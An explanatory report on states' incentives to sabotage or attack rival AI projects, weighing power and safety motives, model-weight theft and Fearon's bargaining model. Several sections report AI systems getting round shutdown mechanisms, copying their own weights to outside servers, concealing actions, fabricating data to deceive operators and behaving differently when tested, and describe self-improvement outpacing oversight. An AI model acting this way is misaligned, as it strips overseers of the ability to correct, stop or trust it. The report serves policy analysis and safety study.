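# Preventive Action Against Rival AI Projects: Fears of Lost Control, Misuse and Stolen Models

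## What preventive action against an AI project means

Preventive action against an artificial intelligence (AI) project is coercion, sabotage or attack by which one state tries to stop another's AI development because of a danger it expects later. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, a precedent that *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites in arguing that states would threaten to sabotage one another's bids for AI dominance. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The paper focuses mainly on projects aimed at superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, urges US policymakers to run an exercise on when and how their country might intervene to stop China from developing artificial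 general intelligence (AGI), a less advanced form of AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks.

An AI project differs from a nuclear one in that its most valuable product is a computer file, which is easy to copy.

### Frontier models and their weights

A frontier model is an AI model at least as capable as any other in existence when its developer builds it. Most are large language models, which take in text, and often images or sound, and produce text or computer code. *Adversarial Distillation* (CNAS, 2026) describes the two phases in which developers make them. During pre-training, the model takes in enormous datasets, including much of the public internet, and learns to predict what comes next in a sequence of text. During post-training, the developer refines the model, partly by having it imitate good solutions to problems and partly by rewarding it when it solves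 hard problems itself.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. There may be trillions of them. In a large model, the file takes up terabytes, which ordinary storage equipment can easily hold.

Making that file is very expensive. RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are now old, and by 2026 CNAS described training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, with runs of more than $1 billion expected in 2027. Using the finished model is cheap by comparison. RAND estimated at the time that it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, GPT-4's reported training cost would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

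Someone who copies the weights therefore avoids nearly all of the expense. According to RAND, running the model then requires only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure it has before training begins. The architecture is compact enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief might work it out from the weights themselves. A company that offers its model over the internet can monitor what customers ask for and refuse some requests, but it can't do this with a copy on someone else's machines, and it can't recall the copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

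In this report, a holder is anyone who has a working copy of a model's weights, whether they developed the model or stole it.

### What a copy does not bring with it

Holders of a model differ greatly in what they can do with it, first because some have far more chips than others. A small group with modest hardware might run a single copy for its own purposes. Running many thousands of copies across an economy or an army requires data centres full of specialised processors, which few states have. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not undercut OpenAI by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. China is much better placed, but CNAS judges that US export controls have left it with a large and growing shortage of computing power. A shortage of chips therefore limits the national strength a thief can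 gain much more than the harm a thief could do with one copy.

Skill is the other reason. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that the know-how behind a model is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, while the weights are a single digital object that a company can isolate and guard. The know-how also changes quickly. For language models between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A holder who has the weights but cannot produce such improvements has a model that loses value relative to the frontier with every new release.

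This limit is real but incomplete. Weights reveal some of the techniques used to make them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge, and know-how also spreads through ordinary channels such as conference talks. A stolen model that is good at research and programming could also help its new holder build the next one.

AI capability spreads in several ways. Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights by a state, a criminal or terrorist group, or an insider. In open release, the developer chooses to publish the weights for anyone to download. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) discusses the example of the Chinese company Moonshot, which released its Kimi K3 model this way. Distillation means questioning one model and training another on its answers, which requires no access to the first model's weights.

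### Prevention and pre-emption

Strategists distinguish preventive action from pre-emption by how close the danger is. A state pre-empts when it strikes first because it believes an enemy is about to attack. It acts preventively when no attack is in sight but it expects its position to worsen, so acting now looks better than waiting. Attacking missile crews who are preparing to launch is pre-emption, while attacking a factory that would build such missiles in five years is prevention.

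Karl Mueller of RAND applies the idea of preventive action to AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He considers a state that tries to halt or impede a rival's "real or imagined progress toward more advanced AI". He defines preventive attacks as the use of armed force or related means, such as cyberattacks, to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict or to remove a threat altogether. The definition is deliberately loose, but it excludes the tools of normal peaceful competition, such as export controls and hiring away a rival's engineers.

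Nearly everything a state might do to an unfinished AI model counts as preventive in this sense, because a model in training is not yet harming anyone. The attacker acts on a forecast that the project will succeed, or fail dangerously, and that the result will be bad enough to justify force today. Such forecasts can be badly wrong, and Mueller stresses that leaders' beliefs about AI affect the chance of conflict more than the real state of the technology does. In practice, the line between prevention and pre-emption can blur. A government convinced that its rival was days from finishing an AI system able to disable its nuclear forces might describe a raid on the data centre as pre-emption, though the rival would certainly reject that description.

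Preventive action ranges from nearly undetectable acts to open war. Espionage damages nothing, and many governments regard it as routine, but it is included here because a state must learn how far a project has got before it can decide whether to stop it. Spies may also steal the model's weights. Covert sabotage harms the project while hiding who did it and perhaps that anyone did; Hendrycks and colleagues mention operations that degrade a training run. An open cyberattack disables computers or the services they rely on in a way that the victim notices at once. Physical attack means destroying things or killing people, and extends to firing missiles at data centres. The term "strike" covers any forcible act from covert sabotage to missile attack, so different writers can mean very different things by it.

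Mueller lists as possible targets laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves, and the people who build or finance them. He sorts the acts by how extreme they are and how easily the victim can tell who was responsible, since both affect how the victim is likely to respond. Wrecking a data centre invites retaliation because the victim knows who did it, but a victim whose training run keeps going wrong may blame bad engineering for months.

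Threats also count as preventive action. A state can make a rival slow down by threatening its data centres, without damaging anything, if the rival believes the threat.

### Loss of control and misuse

One argument for stopping a rival's AI project is that AI could make the rival more powerful. The other is that the project could cause harm that the rival's government may not want either, which could happen in two ways.

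Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. For example, a company might let an AI system run its computer network, and the system might copy itself to outside servers and keep working after staff order a shutdown. The staff have lost control if they can neither halt the system nor undo what it has done. Parts of this scenario have already occurred. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) collects evidence that models can get round shutdown mechanisms and copy their own weights to external servers. The paper still classes loss of control as hypothetical because it found no hard evidence of the full condition, in which human operators can no longer contain the outcome.

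Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by people to cause serious harm, with the system doing what its user asks. A terrorist cell without a trained biologist might have a model guide it through designing and producing a contagious pathogen. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, thinks it obvious that if AI gave individuals everywhere this ability, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try to use it. He worries somewhat more about individuals, laboratory accidents and non-state groups, such as terrorist or criminal organisations, than about governments, which face retaliation and have populations of their own to protect from infection.

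Loss of control depends mostly on how well a developer builds and supervises its system, while misuse depends on who can get access to the system and what safeguards constrain them. A competent, well-meaning laboratory with poor security could keep its system under control and still enable strangers to misuse it.

### US and Chinese developers in December 2026

The most capable models come from several US companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. US developers have built every frontier model since 2023, according to an index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. China's strengths are its many developers and its open models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers, and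 the best models that anyone can download are Chinese.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier vary. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared public releases on a common scale on 3 December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level an earlier Claude model reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Government testers have found wider gaps. In April the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and its British counterpart estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, as The Decoder reported.

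These figures come from different models, months and tests, so they conflict less than they seem to. The gap also varies with the task. Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in one ranking of front-end coding when it appeared in July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Taken together, the figures can fairly be read as a lag of three to eight months. Raschka cautions that his own numbers cover only models the public can use, and that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

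One theft could wipe out a lead of that length, at least until the next model arrives. Some governments might count on such a theft. Mueller suggests that China's leaders could be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, obtain the results through espionage and then try to put them to better use. In that case, sabotage would only damage the work they hoped to steal.

The possibility that a rival's AI model will be stolen complicates the ordinary case for a strike. A state may have a power motive for stopping the rival's project, because success would make the rival much stronger than the state. It may also have a safety motive, because the project's failure or misuse would harm everyone, whoever is ahead. If thieves are likely to copy the model's weights, the rival's advantage may not last, so there is less reason to fear its power. But the theft would also put the model in more hands,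 some of them less careful than the developer's. The expectation of theft could therefore make a strike either more or less attractive.

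## Two reasons to stop a rival: the power it would gain and the danger it creates

A state that expects AI to make it much stronger has good reason to reassure its rivals, since one of them might attack the project before it succeeds. It could make concessions now and promise to show restraint later, but nobody could enforce that promise once the state is strong.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, traces preventive war to a commitment problem. War is costly to both sides, so two rational states should be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. Sometimes such a settlement exists, but one side will later have an incentive to break it and no higher authority can enforce it. This problem can arise even when both governments agree about who is stronger and understand each other's motives perfectly.

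According to Fearon, a declining state attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. His example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans without attacking anyone, and German and Austrian leaders thought this might break up Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but the promise would have been so clearly unenforceable that it wasn't worth making. Fearon doubts that this reasoning caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk one.

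A government might fear a rival's AI for similar reasons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists four advantages that enthusiasts expect from AGI: irresistible offensive and cyber forces, defences that work even against a nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate an adversary's politics. Any of these would let the rival demand more in every later dispute.

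### The condition for preventive war

Fearon's model has two states, A and B, which divide something of value between them every year (he calls the intervals periods). A is rising and B is declining. Each year A proposes how much to take, and B either accepts or goes to war. A war settles the matter permanently, and the winner takes everything from then on. The model uses four quantities:

- p₁ is the probability that A would win a war in the first year.
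- p₂ is the higher probability that A would win from the second year onwards.
- c is the cost of war to B, paid once. If c is 2, the war costs B as much as going without the whole prize for two years.
- δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the states value next year's gains compared with this year's. At 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain now.

B does better by attacking in the first year whenever

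δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The left side is roughly the power B is about to lose, and the right side is the cost of war, very heavily reduced. The condition comes from comparing what B gets from fighting with what it gets from waiting. If B fights at once, it can expect (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c, which is its chance of winning multiplied by the value of holding the prize for good, minus the cost of war. If B waits, A will take a share of p₂ + c(1 − δ) every year from the second, because that is the most B will tolerate without fighting. The most A can do to buy B off is to take nothing in the first year. The cost of war counts for so little because B saves it by keeping the peace but then loses most of the saving in concessions, as A exploits B's reluctance to fight.

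Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.4 to 0.7, δ is 0.9, and war would cost each side 2. The left side is 0.63 − 0.40 = 0.23 and the right side is 0.02, so B attacks. Attacking is worth 4 to B. Waiting is worth at most 1.9, because the most B could get is the whole prize for one year and a tenth of it each year afterwards.

Both states would do better than in a war if they split the prize equally every year. Each would get 5, while war would give B 4 and A only 2. But from the second year, A could break the agreement and take nine tenths of the prize, and B knows it. Fearon points out that B also has a commitment problem. If B could bind itself to fight in the second year rather than accept A's larger demands, it would not need to fight in the first.

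With these numbers, B would give way instead of fighting if its losses from war exceeded the value of the entire prize for five years, even though A would then take everything. Nuclear-armed states face losses on that scale in an all-out war. Fearon has argued, in the 2025 collection, that AGI would not remove a well-prepared nuclear power's ability to retaliate, which limits how much a rival's chances of winning could improve. A covert strike on an AI project would cause far smaller losses than a war, but it might only delay the project, whereas a war in the model settles the dispute permanently.

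### How expected theft weakens the power motive

A stolen copy of A's model could reduce A's advantage by giving B some of the same capabilities, or shorten it by letting B catch up after a while. The table extends the numerical example to these cases. In each, attacking immediately is still worth 4 to B.

| How A's chance of winning changes | B's best result from waiting | B's choice |
|---|---|---|
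| Jumps from 0.4 to 0.7 and stays there | 1.9 | Attack |
| Rises only to 0.45, because B gets a copy | 4.15 | Wait |
| Jumps to 0.7 for two years, then returns to 0.4 | 3.92 | Attack |
| Jumps to 0.7 for one year, then returns to 0.4 | 4.24 | Wait |
| Rises to 0.7 in five equal yearly steps | 4.06 | Wait |

In the one-year case, B waits even though A would take the entire prize during its year of superiority. The figures are illustrative, and no government could measure its prospects so exactly, but they show that theft can make B prefer peace without eliminating A's advantage. The last row shows that the speed of the shift matters even without theft. If power shifts gradually, A can compensate B at each step, which it cannot do if the whole shift comes at once. Powell (2006) found that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, underlies the several kinds of commitment problem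 Fearon had described.

Fearon noted that a rising state may avoid attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let others make compensating gains, and sometimes did. If B stole A's model, the effect would be similar, but without A's consent. B would therefore not have to rely on A's promises, but it would need reliable spies and enough chips to turn the stolen model into national power.

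A short lead can also be dangerous because A may want to use it before it disappears. In the one-year case, if war lowered A's result by less than 0.6 instead of by 2, A would gain more by fighting during that year than by letting its lead lapse. B would foresee this and attack first, because its expected result from waiting would drop back to 1.9. So theft reassures B only if A can't do anything irreversible while ahead, such as destroying B's means of retaliation.

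### Spying instead of attacking

Mueller suggests that China's leaders might plan to let the Americans reach AGI first and then steal it, in which case a preventive attack could look counterproductive to them. He adds that they may also doubt whether Washington could effectively control and use an AGI owned by a private American laboratory, which would be another reason to worry less about losing the race.

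The strategy depends on the theft succeeding in time. If American companies made their weights much harder to steal, Chinese leaders who had been relying on espionage would have to reconsider whether they could safely wait.

Mueller offers no evidence that Beijing has adopted the approach he describes, but it fits CNAS's findings on Chinese policy. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it isn't the guiding aim of China's AI community the way it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be. A government that cares more about using AI than about inventing it first can accept being second for a while.

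Besides an exercise on stopping a Chinese AGI, CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to "reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first". The more confident American officials were that they could steal a Chinese AGI quickly, the less reason they would have to take great risks to prevent it. CNAS also argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military strength, and might sometimes fail.

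Press accounts mostly emphasised bombing. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha, 2026) said in its headline, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心*, that an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centres, and it said the idea pushed technological competition towards a shooting war. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, began by suggesting that the plan was simply to bomb the competition. The official in that title is Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report.

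The recommendation is for an exercise, and its published wording mentions neither bombs nor data centres, but the body of the report does discuss strikes. The passages that Wilkins quotes concern a state that has fallen behind and might sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Another line reads "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". The French site Developpez, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, also quotes his warning that this would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event, Stokes said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. It is therefore fair to say that he wants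 the government to think about military strikes, but not that he proposes carrying them out. Officials in Beijing, who have to judge American intentions, could easily miss the difference.

### Which beliefs make an attack more likely

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND studied when fears about AGI might lead a state to attack. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, worked through three scenarios using a framework of variables. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four main ones from a later version of the study:

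- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how effective the available preventive strategies would be
- how much those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a future in which the rival makes excessive demands once it is stronger.

Attack is most likely, in their view, if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater still if leaders expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first country. According to Clark, this is awkward for government advisers, because convincing politicians that AI will be enormously powerful may also make them readier to use force over it.

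The pace at which AI spreads can reduce the pressure to attack in two ways. If it spreads slowly through the leader's own economy and armed forces, rivals have time to respond before the leader's power grows much. The leader's advantage also won't last long if AI spreads quickly to other countries, including through the theft of model weights. In the same collection as Mueller, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time. They add that uncertainty about the size and duration of even a temporary lead would discourage dramatic action. If they are right, the power motive may be fairly weak even without theft.

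Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Their framework helps explain why. An attack becomes attractive only when leaders expect a large loss of power, believe that force can prevent it, and think they can avoid escalation to a general war that would bring about the ruin they fear. Leaders facing a nuclear-armed rival with many separate laboratories would find it hard to believe all three. Mueller offers historical support, noting that wars between states have been rare, especially in the past 80 years, and that leaders usually avoid risks they know to be large.

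However, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops it. Even if war is unlikely, sabotage may not be. Great powers have reasons to avoid a major war, but Mueller thinks limited or concealable actions are harder to deter because they look cheaper and safer. He also warns that small conflicts can grow into large ones.

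Burdette and Demelash also think a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The framework suggests some reasons. A state that already has AGI knows what its rival is about to gain, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. If AGI has improved the leader's forces, the leader may also be able to strike more effectively and at less risk. The laggard would be attacking a country that was already stronger, or might soon be.

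Theft affects the expected shift in power more directly than it affects the other three variables. Leaders who expect a model to leak can still believe that AGI will transform economies and armies, but they have less reason to believe that the first country to build it will stay ahead. Theft also makes preventive strategies less effective, since destroying the original project achieves less once someone else has a copy. It does little to change the cost of attacking the developer, although anyone trying to stop every holder would have more countries to attack. Theft could raise or lower expectations of conflict, because a stolen copy might make a country feel safer, but discovering the theft might make its rival more hostile.

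Theft could therefore give the leading state more reason to attack and the lagging state less. Suppose the United States had an AGI and learned that China had just stolen it. China would no longer have much to gain from attacking the American project, but American leaders would be about to lose their monopoly and might consider striking the Chinese data centres that could run the copy. Burdette and Demelash consider this kind of attack more likely.

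### Fear of the project itself

The political scientist Jack Levy defines prevention as a way to forestall an unfavourable shift in relative power. The safety motive does not fit that definition, because it concerns loss of control and misuse, regardless of who is ahead. The fear that the rival government itself might use a well-controlled AI to coerce others belongs to the power motive.

Both reasons can apply to the same project, and writers often give them together. Hendrycks and colleagues base their case for sabotage on both the danger that a state will lose control of its AI and the danger that it will keep control. CNAS lists large-scale loss of control among five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China, alongside economic growth and new military capabilities. An accident that harmed only China might suit an American government that cared only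 about power, but an accident that spread abroad would threaten both countries.

In the power case, A's gain is B's loss, so the two states have opposite interests in how far the project gets. In the safety case, an accident would hurt A as well. A may go ahead anyway because it underestimates the danger, or because it receives the benefits while much of the harm falls on others. Suppose that a project would be worth 10 to A but has a one in ten chance of causing a disaster that does 80 in harm to each state. A's expected loss is 8, so it comes out 2 ahead and continues. B has the same expected loss and no benefit. Together they would be 6 better off without the project, so B could pay A enough to stop it and still be better off.

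If B wants to stop A because of the danger, some remedies may work that would be useless against the power motive. B can show A evidence that the risk is higher than A thinks, help A make its system safer, or pay A to delay. Some of these could fail because of a commitment problem, since A may promise to be careful and then cut corners where B can't see. But if the safeguards work and the project succeeds, B has no reason to object.

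### Four test cases

It can be hard to tell which motive a government has, because safety is the more respectable reason to give. The following cases separate the two motives by varying who is ahead and how careful the developer is.

If an ally's laboratory is about to train a highly capable system with poor safeguards, a government has little reason to fear the power the ally would gain, but an escaped system would endanger the ally's friends as well as its enemies. A government motivated by safety should therefore want the project stopped or made safe, though it would probably use inspections, technical help and pressure over chip supplies long before it considered force. If a government tolerates practices in its own or an ally's laboratories that it calls intolerable in a rival's, its main concern is probably power.

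A careful rival with a decisive lead presents the opposite problem. Its developers test their system thoroughly, can shut it down, and guard the weights well. This leaves little safety motive for a strike, but the power motive is at its strongest, because good control makes the AI more useful to the rival's government and good security makes the lead last longer. Proof that the AI was perfectly safe would not ease the fear of what a stronger state would demand. The prospect of theft would affect the power motive most in this case, because the weaker state fears a lasting lead and theft could shorten it.

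If a reckless laboratory trails its competitors, its success would hardly change the balance of power, so a government concerned only with relative strength could ignore it. But the danger depends on how capable the system is in absolute terms. A laboratory that is eight months behind reaches a hazardous level of capability eight months after the leader, and it may have worse safeguards because it is hurrying to catch up. Safety could justify stopping it, though this would remove only part of the danger if several other laboratories were taking the same risks. A theft could quickly change the situation by giving the trailing laboratory a model that it had neither built nor learned to supervise.

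The last case is a rival that will share everything it develops. If others receive the model at the same time and can use it equally well, the rival gains no special advantage and the power motive disappears. These conditions are hard to meet. A country with few chips would get much less from free weights than a country with many data centres. A promise to share also has the weakness Fearon identified, because a state that has pulled ahead may decide to keep its model. Publishing the weights solves that problem for the published model, since nobody can take them back, but the developer can still withhold the next one.

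Sharing the system does not remove the safety motive. More organisations would be running a system that may be hard to control, and any terrorists it could help would be able to download it if it were published. A state that feared only the rival's power should welcome an announcement that the system will be shared, but a state worried about safety might become more willing to act before the release. Sharing with a few governments would be less dangerous than publishing for everyone, though the rival would have to rely on every recipient to guard its copy.

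### A comparison with climate intervention

*Contesting the Climate* (Muhammet Bas and Aseem Mahajan, 2020) studies a similar problem in solar geoengineering, a set of proposed methods for cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight away, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. One country could lower temperatures everywhere, including in countries that didn't want it to. A neighbour might then object for reasons unrelated to the balance of power, such as the effect on its harvests.

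In their model, countries prefer different temperatures. Each can cool the climate, use counter-geoengineering to warm it again, or use military force to stop another country from changing it. If preferences differ enough, countries may waste a lot of money pushing the temperature in opposite directions. Under certain conditions, a country prefers military intervention. Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate to avoid these outcomes, but cooperation becomes less attractive if they struggle to monitor interventions or identify who was responsible.

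The model supports the idea that harm crossing a border can be a reason for force even if the country causing it isn't becoming stronger. It also suggests that inspection would matter for AI, since a government that can't see how a rival's laboratory operates can't easily tell whether the rival is keeping an agreement to be careful.

Countries in the geoengineering model disagree because they want different temperatures, whereas no government wants an AI system to escape its control. That should make agreement on AI safety easier, if governments also agree on how large the danger is. But AI is harder to deal with in other ways. Counter-geoengineering lets an aggrieved country undo some of the harm without attacking anyone, and nothing comparable is available against an AI model that has escaped or spread. A country that destroyed geoengineering equipment could also expect temperatures to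 recover, because the cooling is temporary, whereas destroying a laboratory does not affect copies of its model elsewhere.

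## The fear that a rival will lose control of its AI

A government that wanted to stop a rival's project by force, for fear that its developers would lose control of their system, would have to believe five things:

1. The project may produce a system that its makers cannot control.
2. The harm would reach the state that is considering action.
3. Outsiders can tell a reckless project from a careful one.
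4. Stopping the project would lower the total risk, and would not merely hand the lead to another risky project.
5. No cheaper remedy exists.

The argument fails if any of these five premises is false. A government that was 80% sure of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true, would be only 33% sure that all five were true.

### Research that outruns oversight

Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways people could lose control of AI. People could gradually hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back, someone could deliberately release a dangerous system, or automated AI research could move faster than its safeguards. A foreign state would find the last danger the easiest to attack, because it arises inside a particular project.

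Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research and development without human involvement, in which each generation of AI systems designs the next. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

Suppose thorough safety testing takes three months. If a new generation of AI appears once a year, the testers finish long before the next one arrives. At ten times that pace, a new generation appears about every five weeks, and two more arrive before the testers finish. The testers could use AI to work faster, but then they would have to trust the AI doing the testing. Developers also cannot rehearse the later stages without risking the disaster they want to avoid.

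Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people start such a process at full speed. This is a judgement, not a calculated probability. Their conclusion also depends on the speed, since a developer could stop after each generation to test it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who wants to race for superintelligence should expect a high risk of losing control of it, though the paper takes no position on how likely that loss is. The usual reason for racing is that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. That would require AI to improve extremely fast, because otherwise other states would keep up or intervene. But such rapid progress would leave little time to develop methods of control, and an uncontrolled system able to defeat the armed forces of a great power would also threaten the state that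 built it. A government that expects slower progress can reject this argument, but it also has less reason to race.

### How much risk rivals might accept

Before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how large a risk would be acceptable, and Compton put the limit at three in a million. Calculations suggested the risk was lower, so the test went ahead.

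Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with a future AI race, in which officials might accept a risk of 10% or more if they thought they would otherwise fall behind a rival. A 10% risk is more than 33,000 times Compton's limit. The 10% figure is a prediction about what governments might tolerate under pressure, and nobody has measured an actual project's risk at that level.

The atomic scientists could also compare their limit with a calculation from known physics. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate the chance that a future system will escape their control, so a government that adopted Compton's limit could not show that any advanced project, including its own, met it.

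### Evidence from late 2026

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

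Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Models improve through both better methods and more computing power, so if only the methods arrive faster, they must arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps ten, because new ideas become harder to find, and warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

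Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that, according to a document dated one day earlier, the company did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met it. The two statements can both be true because the earlier one concerns only that model.

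These findings make it more credible that research could outpace oversight, but they measure the speed of research, not loss of control. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw signs that it might soon. Fully autonomous research of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues fear had therefore not begun at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed with the company that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe.

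Models may not do what their users want. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collect evidence that models can conceal their actions, fabricate data to deceive their operators and learn deception when training rewards it. Models can also pursue unintended goals that worked well in training but fail in new situations.

A model can deceive its operators without escaping, and they may still be able to shut it down. Nobody can calculate the probability of catastrophe from a list of such cases. But deception would be more dangerous in a system that was designing its successor. Good test results are limited evidence of safety, because models can behave differently when they detect a test.

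### Whether the harm would cross a border

The danger to other countries depends on how the rival loses control. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a system that copies itself to scattered data centres, steals money to finance its plans and eventually spreads engineered diseases. Such a system would threaten distant countries as much as the country where it was developed.

A country could lose control of its AI gradually, if its companies and armed forces came to rely on AI for so many decisions that turning it off would cause a collapse. That country would suffer first, and a rival might even benefit from its difficulties. Destroying a laboratory would not solve the problem, because the systems would already be running throughout the economy.

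Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than all at once. They propose a warning scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers worrying behaviour seen only in research, and Level 3 covers repeated incidents with a consistent pattern in products that people use. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work and there is large-scale harm. A foreign government could hardly claim to be in danger at the lower levels, but by Level 5 a strike on the original developer might come too late.

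A state considering force would therefore need evidence both that the project could produce a system able to cause harm abroad and that its developers might lose control of it. In many accidents, developers would lose control of a system that could not cause harm abroad.

### What a foreign government could observe

A large AI project is hard to hide. Katzke and Futerman note that a rival could watch its energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and researchers. The rival could learn the project's size from these signs, and perhaps how quickly it was growing, but would learn much less about whether the staff tested their models properly or whether anyone had the authority to stop a dangerous experiment.

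METR had far better access than a foreign government could expect, but the public received only part of what it learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because the company wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a spy who obtained all of it might not know what to conclude.

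METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. The result would have been especially useful to a government worried about safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

Published statements can also mislead without being false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

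Public models are another source of evidence, but laboratories keep their best systems private for a time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the public models alone could be consistent with a one-time jump in progress that otherwise continued at its old rate, but that the acceleration is clear once Anthropic's internal models are included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Mowshowitz also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If a specialist in the same country as the laboratories could underestimate the pace, a foreign intelligence agency could too.

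*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the public models METR tests are getting harder to measure, even for specialists with direct access to them.

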